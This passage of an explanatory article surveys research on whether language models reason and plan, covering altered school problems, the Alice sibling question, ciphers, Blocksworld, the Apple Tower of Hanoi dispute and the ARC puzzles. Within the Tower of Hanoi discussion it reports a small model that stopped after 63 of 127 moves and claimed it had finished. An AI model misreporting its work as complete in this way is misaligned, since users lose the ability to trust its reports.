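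The irrelevant clause had an effect far too large to be due to chance. But school problems rarely contain a number the solver doesn't need, so a pupil who assumes every number matters will usually be right. Some of the altered problems also encourage the mistake. In one, the solver must work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview left out the donated items and answered $39. Some people would probably do the same, since mentioning the donation would otherwise be odd.

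Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight solved problems in which the correct solution ignored the extra clause. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. If these two models had failed on problems like the kiwi one only because they were following a convention of school problems, the examples should have corrected them.

### Alice's brother

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading models of the time on four versions of a simple question, such as how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has three brothers and six sisters. The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. Each model got each version at least 30 times with each style of prompt. GPT-4o was right 65 percent of the time on average and Claude 3 Opus 43 percent. Most of the others stayed below 20 percent, and several never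 gave a correct answer.

Accuracy varied widely between versions of the problem, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had one brother and four sisters. Nezhurina and colleagues treated the versions as the same problem with different numbers, and took the variation as a sign that the models generalized poorly. Two of the four versions also mention the sisters before the brothers, but this shouldn't matter to someone who has understood the question.

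Changing the question at the end ruled out several simpler explanations for the failures. The new versions asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that always failed the original question got nearly all of these right. Counting the girls requires including Alice, so the models could do that, but they failed when they had to take her brother's point of view first. Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised the average scores, though the word "she" already showed this.

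These results show that the models of early 2024 were unreliable on an easy problem, but they don't show that the models never reasoned. Nezhurina and colleagues read the better models' answers and found that correct answers mostly came with correct working. They wrote that reasoning was present but fragile. A model that had memorized an answer would also be unlikely to get two or three of the versions right, since each has a different answer.

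### Rare ciphers and altered alphabets

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues started from the training goal instead of a known weakness. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text would do better on tasks that are common in text, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They tested this with ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Internet users have long hidden jokes and spoilers with a shift of 13, which turns "stay" into "fgnl". A shift of two, which turns "stay" into "uvca", is just as easy to undo but much rarer online.

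GPT-4 did far better on the common cipher than on rare ones. Even with the common cipher, it decoded 51 percent of messages that were likely sentences but only 13 percent of those that were unlikely strings of words. In October 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1-preview, which did much better overall and improved most on rare versions of common tasks. But it still decoded more of the most likely messages (about 92 percent) than of the least likely (47 percent).

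So they had correctly predicted the direction of the errors in a new kind of model, which few skeptics had done. But the prediction was about degree, and it doesn't imply that a model lacks a method for decoding. People also decode a sensible message more reliably than a random one, because they notice when a word comes out wrong.

The best-known dispute over changed problems is about letter-string analogies, puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter had used since the 1980s to study how people see one situation as like another. For example, if abcd changes to abce, most people say ijkl should change to ijkm, because the last letter moved one step along the alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 equaled or beat university students on most of these and similar puzzles, with no training on them.

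Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the familiar alphabet, and in 2024 they published tests with altered ones. If e and m trade places, for example, the alphabet begins a, b, c, d, m, f, g and later runs j, k, l, e, n. The first string, abcd, now changes to abcm, so ijkl should change to ijke. The answer ijkm would be based on the ordinary alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell gave such puzzles to both people and models. People's scores stayed high, but those of the GPT models, including GPT-4, fell sharply.

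Webb and his co-authors replied that the altered puzzles require the solver to find each letter's position in an arbitrary list, and that language models are bad at counting for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. GPT-4 still had to work out what had changed in the first string and apply that change to the second, so this is a good answer to the charge that it couldn't draw the analogy. It doesn't support the claim that the model alone matches people, since the people in Lewis and Mitchell's study solved the puzzles without a computer program.

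### Reasoning models and the Alice problem

The results above come from GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models of 2024. Developers have since replaced all of these models several times.

In later versions of their paper, Nezhurina and colleagues reported that o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, still gave uneven results on variants of the Alice problem. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested models on six versions of a related problem about Alice's friends. It found that accuracy varied widely across versions for smaller reasoning models trained on stronger models' written working. Accuracy varied much less for o1-preview and o3-mini, and it was also higher. This suggests that a model can learn to imitate a better model's written working without becoming equally reliable.

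### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published a much larger test, *Humanity's First Exam*. They collected questions that are easy for people and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. Some are text only, and 58 percent come with an image. In one, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Each question has variants with the same logic but different names, order or layout, making 136 families of four, or 544 questions in all. The questions are new, and four-fifths of them remain private, which limits contamination.

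They put each question to a model six times, without tools. The ordinary score is the share of right answers. The stricter score is the chance of getting 16 right answers out of 16, four for each question in a family. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers picked from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. Six right answers give 1, five give 5/15, or one third, and four give 1/15. The family's score is the product for its four questions, so one slip in 24 tries cuts it to a third.

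| Model (November 2026) | One try | All 16 right | All 16 right, math and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
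| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

The five best of the 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on one try and averaged 86 percent on the stricter score. That drop is smaller than it would be if the errors were random. A model with a 97.8 percent chance of being right each time would get 16 in a row only 70 percent of the time, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so 92.4 percent of the time. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong repeatedly.

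Kelly and colleagues found the same pattern in the other strong models. When one of the top 12 failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one of the four, and the models tended to fail the same one. In a spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with one variant but little trouble with the other three. Recall of a familiar version can't easily explain this, because all four versions were new. Something in that variant was probably hard for models in general, even though the researchers had checked that its logic was the same. The swings on the Alice problem could have a similar cause.

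Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73 percent of wrong answers. In another 8 percent, the model solved the well-known form of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise, which is the error skeptics would predict. These errors made up less than 1 percent of all the answers the 18 models gave. That figure doesn't measure how often the models would make this error on altered puzzles, since only some of the questions were of that kind, and another model sorted the errors. But on questions without images, the nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83 to 97 percent of families, which is hard to reconcile with the limit claim that such systems can only repeat familiar solutions.

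The exam is also harder for models than everyday use would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a panel had failed it in mid-2026. This selection affects the results less than it might have, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions.

Models that reasoned longer before answering did much better on text questions but only slightly better on visual ones. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on math and symbols, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 on vision. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7 percent on the whole exam at its high setting and 8 percent with no reasoning.

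*The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026) tested whether nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, choose a way of reasoning that suits the problem. It concluded that models respond to how a problem looks and not to what it requires. All nine answered with extended reasoning switched off, so the study supports the skeptics' claim of failure for 2026 models that answer directly, but provides little evidence about the same models when they are allowed to work through a problem.

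### How people do on the same questions

Kelly and colleagues chose 315 candidate questions for Humanity's First Exam because they seemed easy. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper and no calculator, and a single person got 80.3 percent of them right. The researchers then removed every question that more than one of the four had missed, along with others that were unclear. People scored 90.8 percent on the remaining questions, below the best models' scores on one try. Nobody has measured how often a person would get all 16 answers in a family right, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 percent.

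People did best on visual questions and worst on math and logic, and the models did the reverse. One question was about an event that never happened. Three of the four people answered it by naming a real treaty, which is much the same mistake that led Hofstadter to call GPT-3 clueless.

Several earlier studies assumed human scores without measuring them. Wu and colleagues hypothesized that people could handle the altered rules given enough time. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect such variation from a schoolchild who understood mathematics. Nezhurina and colleagues described the Alice problem as easy for humans. They may all be right, but *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) shows why it is worth checking. People who took its test of everyday reasoning scored low on questions about causes. When participants retook the questions they had missed, their answers were moderately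 consistent, so the errors were not all lapses of attention.

A drop in a model's score is evidence of recall only to the extent that someone reasoning through the problems would not show the same drop. If schoolchildren also subtracted the small kiwis a third of the time, GPT-4o's result on the irrelevant clauses would look like an ordinary human mistake. The lack of human scores matters less for GPT-4's sums in base 8 and base 9, since most people have practiced neither and have no reason to find one much harder than the other.

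## Planning tasks and the Tower of Hanoi dispute

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers who test language models on planning can check every step of an answer with a program and make a problem longer without changing its rules. They can also compare the models with classical planners, which are much older programs that search systematically through the possible actions.

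### Retrieving a plan or making one

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, worked on planning long before ChatGPT. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argued that language models do "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely answer word by word from patterns in its training data. The answer may be a combination nobody has written before and may look like a plan, but on this view nothing in the process ensures that each action is possible when its turn comes.

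Kambhampati divided planning into knowing the relevant facts and assembling actions into a sequence that works. A model asked to plan a wedding can list a venue, a caterer and invitations just by knowing the facts. Assembly is harder because one action can undo what another needs. He thought many papers crediting language models with planning had tested only knowledge of the facts, or had let a person keep prompting until the plan came out right. He compared the repeated prompting to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

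He also wrote that if extra training on planning problems raised the scores, it would only have turned planning into retrieval from memory. On its own, this claim would let him dismiss any score a trained model got. But he also made the testable prediction that a system that retrieves plans should do badly without the familiar words.

### A Blocksworld problem under two sets of names

Kambhampati's group built the benchmark *PlanBench* for this purpose (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). It uses problems from Blocksworld, a standard exercise in planning research in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. The main set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and the shortest solutions take 2 to 16 steps.

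In one problem, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The hand has to take the yellow block off and put it down before it can pick up the orange block. "Mystery" Blocksworld contains the same problem with different names. The blocks become objects a to d, "is on top of" becomes "craves", and the goal is that object c craves object a.

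| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Feast object d from object c |
| 2 | Put down yellow | Succumb object d |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack object c |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | Overcome object c from object a |

A program called VAL checks the answers. It keeps a list of what is true in the current position. Before each action, it checks the conditions for that action and, if they all hold, updates the list. At the end it compares the position with the goal. If a model began the Mystery plan with "attack object c", VAL would reject it immediately, because an object can be attacked only if "province" is true of it. "Province" is the new name for having nothing on top, and object d is on object c. The prompt states all these rules, so the solver doesn't need to know anything about blocks.

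Any valid plan counts. GPT-4 solved the plain version of this problem in six steps because it unnecessarily moved the red block to the table, and VAL accepted the plan. The table gives the share of the 600 problems each system solved. Fast Downward is a classical planner.

| System | Plain names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
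| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes on the plain problems more likely came from pattern matching than from reasoning, since new names should not affect reasoning. People would probably find the new names harder too, because it is hard to keep track of which object craves which. Fast Downward is unaffected only because its search does not depend on names.

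A later test with GPT-4 provides better evidence for the skeptics. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) explained in the prompt how to translate the problems back into blocks. GPT-4 could have matched its usual success rate of about a third by translating each problem, solving it, and translating the answer back, but it solved only 10 percent.

### What Kambhampati changed for reasoning models

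Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview within a week of its release. Of the base models they had already tested, Llama 3.1 405B did best on the plain problems, solving 62.6 percent, and none reached 5 percent on the Mystery version. The researchers called o1's scores a "quantum improvement". They wrote that earlier models were roughly "approximate retrievers", while o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner".

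They kept the original claim for base models and listed several ways o1 still fell short. It took about 40 seconds per plain problem, while Fast Downward took a fraction of a second on a personal computer. It cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. On 110 plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks that needed 20 to 40 steps, it solved only 23.6 percent, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

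The group also made 100 plain problems impossible by adding a goal condition that contradicted the others. o1-preview correctly identified 27 as unsolvable, gave an empty plan for 19, and gave a full plan, necessarily wrong, for the other 54. When the problems used random strings for names, it identified only 16 percent of the impossible ones and wrongly labeled 11.5 percent of the solvable ones impossible.

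Kambhampati had long recommended pairing a language model with an outside checker that sends bad plans back with a list of their faults. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) did this with o1-preview, and its score on the 110 longer problems rose from 23.6 to 98.2 percent within seven rounds. Seven fresh attempts without feedback would have solved fewer than 90 percent, even if all the problems had been equally hard, so o1-preview must have made some use of the feedback.

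Kambhampati arguably saved his claim by moving the first model that passed into a new category. In his favor, he and his colleagues announced the change within days and said that o1 had made real progress. But they based the new category on a guess about how o1 worked, since OpenAI kept that secret. DeepSeek-R1, which came out four months later, makes a sharp division between the two categories hard to defend, because it uses the same network as the base model DeepSeek-V3 but was trained differently. If R1 can plan, the limit Kambhampati described comes from a particular way of training and using language models, not from the networks themselves.

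He has continued to question whether the steps a reasoning model writes out are real reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites him among researchers who argue against reading this text as a faithful explanation of how the model reached its answer. A model could plan well even if they are right, so a plan checker can't settle the question.

### Planning competition problems in 2025 and 2026

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave newer models a much harder test of the same kind in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they revised in 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model got one attempt per problem, without tools, and the plan validator VAL checked the plans. The conventional planners used for comparison, including Scorpion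 Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks, had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core.

| System | All 360, plain names | All 360, random strings | 45 Blocksworld, plain | 45 Blocksworld, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
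| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as one of the best planners on a version of Kambhampati's test with new problems, new names and longer plans. GPT-4.1, a base model from April 2025, solved none of the renamed problems. These results support his claim about models that answer directly, but count against the broader claim that no kind of language model can plan.

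Gemini may still have had some help from memory. Its written working shows that it often recognized renamed domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. But recognition can't explain why it did so well. In the four of the eight domains it never recognized, it lost only 7 of its 141 solved problems after renaming, compared with a net loss of 7 out of 104 in the domains it did recognize.

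Gemini often solved Blocksworld by a well-known recipe, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. It could have retrieved this recipe from its training data, but it still had to apply the recipe correctly to a new arrangement of blocks, and this was the assembly that Kambhampati said language models couldn't do.

Scorpion Maidu stayed ahead in several domains, solving 22 Sokoban problems to Gemini's 15 and 31 planetary rover problems to Gemini's 16. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models simplified Sokoban puzzles and found that performance consistently fell once a solution needed more than 25 moves. They suggested that this reflects a fundamental limit on planning ahead. That seems too general, because Corrêa and colleagues report valid plans of more than 200 steps in other domains. In Sokoban the player can push boxes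 but not pull them, so a single bad push can make the puzzle impossible, and a solver has to look further ahead than in Blocksworld.

Corrêa and colleagues included no impossible problems, so their results don't show whether newer models have overcome that weakness. They also accepted plans of any length. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and the classical planners are still much better at it.

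### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known argument about planning began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger one piece at a time. Mirzadeh had also led the study with the kiwi problem.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then

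T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, which gives T(n) = 2^n − 1

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the length of the solution. In the other puzzles, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line, blocks move between stacks, and pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

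"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. It also tested o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's output. Each model got 25 tries at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and a try failed if it contained a single illegal move.

Base models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues called a collapse. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning version of Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight. On the river crossing puzzle, Claude failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings to solve, and usually made its first mistake by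 the fourth crossing. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write shorter reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles, but the models failed at about the same sizes as before. The researchers took this to mean that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding a solution. Skeptics considered this the most striking finding.

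The evidence that models fail to carry out a method they are given is weaker for the checkers puzzle than for the Tower of Hanoi. The checkers method tells the model to try each legal move in turn and back up when it gets stuck, so the model still has to search for the solution. The Tower of Hanoi method determines every move. It appears in many programming textbooks, so the models probably knew it already, which would explain why supplying it didn't help. Still, the Tower of Hanoi result suggests that the models failed to carry out the method correctly, since they had it in front of them.

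In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus wrote that nobody would "solve physics" with systems that couldn't manage eight disks.

### Whether the answers were too long

On June 10, Alex Lawsen posted *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing. Lawsen (2025) objected that a complete list of moves may not fit within a model's output limit. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the reply an "error-ridden joke" and linked to an essay in which Lawsen admitted as much. The reply's arguments can still be checked. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the lists have these lengths.

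| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model with this limit could list the solution for 13 disks or more, so those failures aren't evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues later removed them from the paper. A model that writes the full list once in its working and again in its answer would reach the limit at 12 disks. But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list takes up only 4 percent of it. Marcus made this point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* and granted that the objection was partly true for the larger towers. Lawsen also acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit.

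Lawsen replied that models stop early by choice. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That could explain lists that break off, but it would not explain illegal moves, since a model can save space by leaving moves out. In the eight-disk puzzle, the first illegal move typically came after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model answering directly, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk puzzle and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued to move 63 and stated that it had finished, although the puzzle needs 127 moves.

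A better explanation for some of the failures is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it solves an n-disk puzzle with probability p^(2^n − 1). DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles, which matches a p of about 0.9933. With the same p, a model would solve 81 percent of puzzles with five disks, 43 percent with seven, 3 percent with nine and 0.1 percent with ten. On a graph this would look like a collapse, even though the model's error rate would stay at about one in 150 moves.

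Shojaee and colleagues replied to a related objection by setting R1's temperature to zero, which removes random word choice. R1 then failed at eight disks, slightly earlier than before, so randomness did not cause the failure. However, a model's most probable move can also be wrong.

There is better evidence that a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before the fiftieth move with 12. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come equally late in both puzzles. Since the models also wrote out less reasoning on the larger puzzles, this suggests that they tackled them less carefully. *Lost in Context* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi to study how models behave on long tasks, and calls the problem "context anxiety".

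Marcus also answered the objection that people make mistakes on long puzzles too. He wrote that we build computers to do repetitive work without errors and have every right to expect it. That is a fair demand of a product, but it doesn't support the claim that the models can't reason, because a person who knows the method and slips at move 40 still understands the puzzle.

### Crossings with no solution

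Lawsen's most damaging point was that the river crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen wrote that the models were marked down for correctly recognizing that the puzzle was impossible. The test did contain this mistake, but it isn't clear that the models recognized it, since o1-preview had often produced plans for impossible problems.

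Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles and pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, a solvable case. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran the test using only solvable crossings and found that reasoning models easily solved ones with more than 100 pairs. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they were allowed to solve it in stages.

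The crossing with 100 pairs is easier than its size suggests. It needs a boat that holds at least four, which allows a simple routine where two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and everyone always stays with their own agent. With three pairs and a boat for two, no such routine works and the solver has to search. The rerun shows that models can produce long answers when the pattern is simple. The failure on the small puzzle is still the best evidence in the Apple paper that the models of early 2025 were poor at finding plans.

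### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had failed in the Apple study, did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there were too few trials for firm statistics.

The Apple team answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one would reveal nothing about reasoning. They compared the test to a math exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it. Marcus thought the programs vindicated his long-standing argument that neural networks need to work together with explicit symbolic rules such as computer code.

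The skeptics are right that a model can recall this program, but that is also a reason to doubt that the Tower of Hanoi tests planning at all. The method is famous, and once a solver knows it, every move follows from a fixed rule. Listing a thousand moves mainly tests whether a model can keep applying that rule without making a mistake. A program for a new puzzle with no published solution would be better evidence of planning than either the list of moves or the textbook program.

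For practical work, many planning researchers now prefer programs. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift toward having a language model write a solver for a whole family of problems. People can verify the solver once and then run it with little further use of the model.

### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 required moves correctly. The system called a language model separately for each move, giving it the current position and the rule for choosing the next move. It requested each move several times and accepted an answer only when that answer led the alternatives by a set number of votes.

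A simple calculation shows why voting works so well. Suppose each call is right with probability p, the calls are independent, and there is only one wrong answer to choose from. If an answer wins when it is k votes ahead, the chance of accepting the wrong one is

1 / [1 + (p / (1 − p))^k]

If a model is right 99 percent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes results in about one error per 970,000 moves, so a run of this length would probably contain an error. Requiring a lead of four votes reduces the rate to one error per 96 million moves, and about 99 percent of runs would have no errors. Without voting, a run would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves.

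This is strong evidence that language models can reliably carry out a known method in small pieces. It shows much less about a single model working alone, because the harness kept track of the position, the researchers supplied the rule, and no call had to remember earlier moves or plan ahead. Language models can be part of a system that executes long algorithms, contrary to one reading of the Apple results, but Shojaee and colleagues had tested whether one model could do it in one answer.

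The evidence from 2026 on that narrower question is mixed. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested reasoning models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and reports that performance collapsed sharply once the solution was longer than a model could keep track of. It attributes this to errors that compound as each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

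But the length at which models fail has grown. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5, released two months after the Apple paper, wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem in one attempt without tools. The Tower of Hanoi solution for 10 disks takes 1,023 moves. A model with R1's estimated error rate on that puzzle would have about a one in 100,000 chance of getting 1,729 steps right. The elevator problem is more forgiving, because the elevator can serve its passengers in almost any order, so the plan doesn't prove that GPT-5 could list the 1,023 Hanoi moves.

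## Grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 result of December 2024

A famous puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of reasoning because a model may already know the method. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a test meant to avoid this problem, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which he later renamed ARC-AGI-1. He wrote its 1,000 small puzzles by hand and gave each its own rule so that nobody could prepare for any of them. Language models did very badly on the test for five years, until OpenAI's o3 did well in December 2024.

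### Why Chollet wanted to measure learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase a system's skill as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, ordinary players found within days how to beat it reliably.

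Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns what it knows and what it is shown into new skills. He called this skill-acquisition efficiency and defined intelligence as exactly that. In simplified form, his formula is

I = average over tasks T of [ w_T × θ_T × GD_T / (P_T + E_T) ]

Here θ_T is the skill level the system reaches on task T, and w_T is how much we value the task. GD_T is the generalization difficulty, or how far the final test goes beyond the situations the system practiced on. P_T is the system's priors, the relevant knowledge it had at the start, and E_T is its experience, the relevant information it received while learning.

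Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. They would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. But if the first system needed priors and experience totaling 0.5, the task contributes 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8 to its intelligence. If the second needed a total of 4, the task contributes only 0.1.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because Chollet defined difficulty, priors and experience using the length of the shortest computer program that solves a task, and no general method exists for finding that length. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder of what to hold constant when comparing systems. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions the definition itself, accepting that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubting that it covers everything people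 mean by the word.

### A puzzle worked in text

To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet tried to give both the same starting knowledge. ARC puzzles require no language and no facts about the world. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children typically have before the age of four. Chollet listed four parts:

- Objects: cells that touch or share a color belong together, an object still exists when something covers part of it, and objects can affect each other by contact.
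- Goals: some pairs of grids look like the beginning and end of a purposeful action, such as finding a way through a maze.
- Numbers: counting, comparing, and adding or subtracting small quantities.
- Geometry: lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, changes of size, copying, and being inside or outside something.

In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, usually three. Each pair shows an input and the output that the puzzle's hidden rule produces from it. The solver then gets a new input and has to build the matching output, including its height and width. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colors.

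*Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), a blog post by an OpenAI employee, shows one of the public puzzles as a model receives it, with a digit for each color. Every input grid has ten rows of nine cells, with a column of 5s down the middle, and every output grid has ten rows of four cells. These are a few of the rows.

| Row | Left of the wall | Right of the wall | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, row 4 | 0 0 0 4 | 4 4 0 0 | 0 0 4 4 |
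| Example 2, row 3 | 0 0 0 2 | 2 6 0 0 | 0 0 6 2 |
| Example 2, row 8 | 0 2 2 0 | 2 0 0 0 | 0 2 2 2 |
| New input, row 4 | 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 6 | ? |
| New input, row 8 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 6 0 0 | ? |

The right half folds over the wall onto the left half, like the page of a book. In the first row, 4 4 0 0 becomes 0 0 4 4 and lands on 0 0 0 4, giving 0 0 4 4. Sliding the right half across without flipping it would give 4 4 0 4, which is wrong. Folding also works for every other row in the examples, so the missing rows are 6 1 1 1 and 0 0 6 1. The solver gets credit only if all 40 cells of the answer are right. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and the current rules allow two.

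Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to tackle ARC. He hoped that a program that matched human performance on it could also learn a wide range of other tasks from a handful of demonstrations. But he called such claims speculative and warned that ARC might have "unintelligent shortcuts". As a precedent, he mentioned the hope in the 1970s that work on computer chess would lead to broader abilities.

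### Four sets of puzzles and the human scores

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes four sets of puzzles. The 400 training puzzles, which teach the format and the core knowledge, and the 400 harder evaluation puzzles are public. A private set of 100 is only for programs that run on the organizers' own machines without internet access. Companies like OpenAI don't hand over their models, so the organizers send commercial models another 100 puzzles, the semi-private set, over the internet. The organizers don't publish these puzzles, but the companies could in principle keep them.

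Two people tried the private set and scored 97 and 98 percent, and together they solved every puzzle. In a larger study, about ten paid online workers attempted each public evaluation puzzle, and 99 percent of the puzzles had at least one solver. This shows that the puzzles are solvable, but not that most people can solve them. If each worker had only a 40 percent chance of solving a given puzzle, at least one of ten workers would still solve it 99.4 percent of the time. An earlier estimate put the average person's score at about 85 percent, but on the easier training puzzles.

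### From 0 to 55 percent

| When | System | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Public evaluation | 0% |
| 2020 | Best contest entry | Private | 20% |
| 2023 | Best contest entry | Private | 33% |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | Semi-private | 5% |
| September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Semi-private | 14% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Semi-private | 18% |
| Late 2024 | Jeremy Berman's hybrid | Semi-private | 53.6% |
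| November 2024 | MindsAI | Private | 55.5% |
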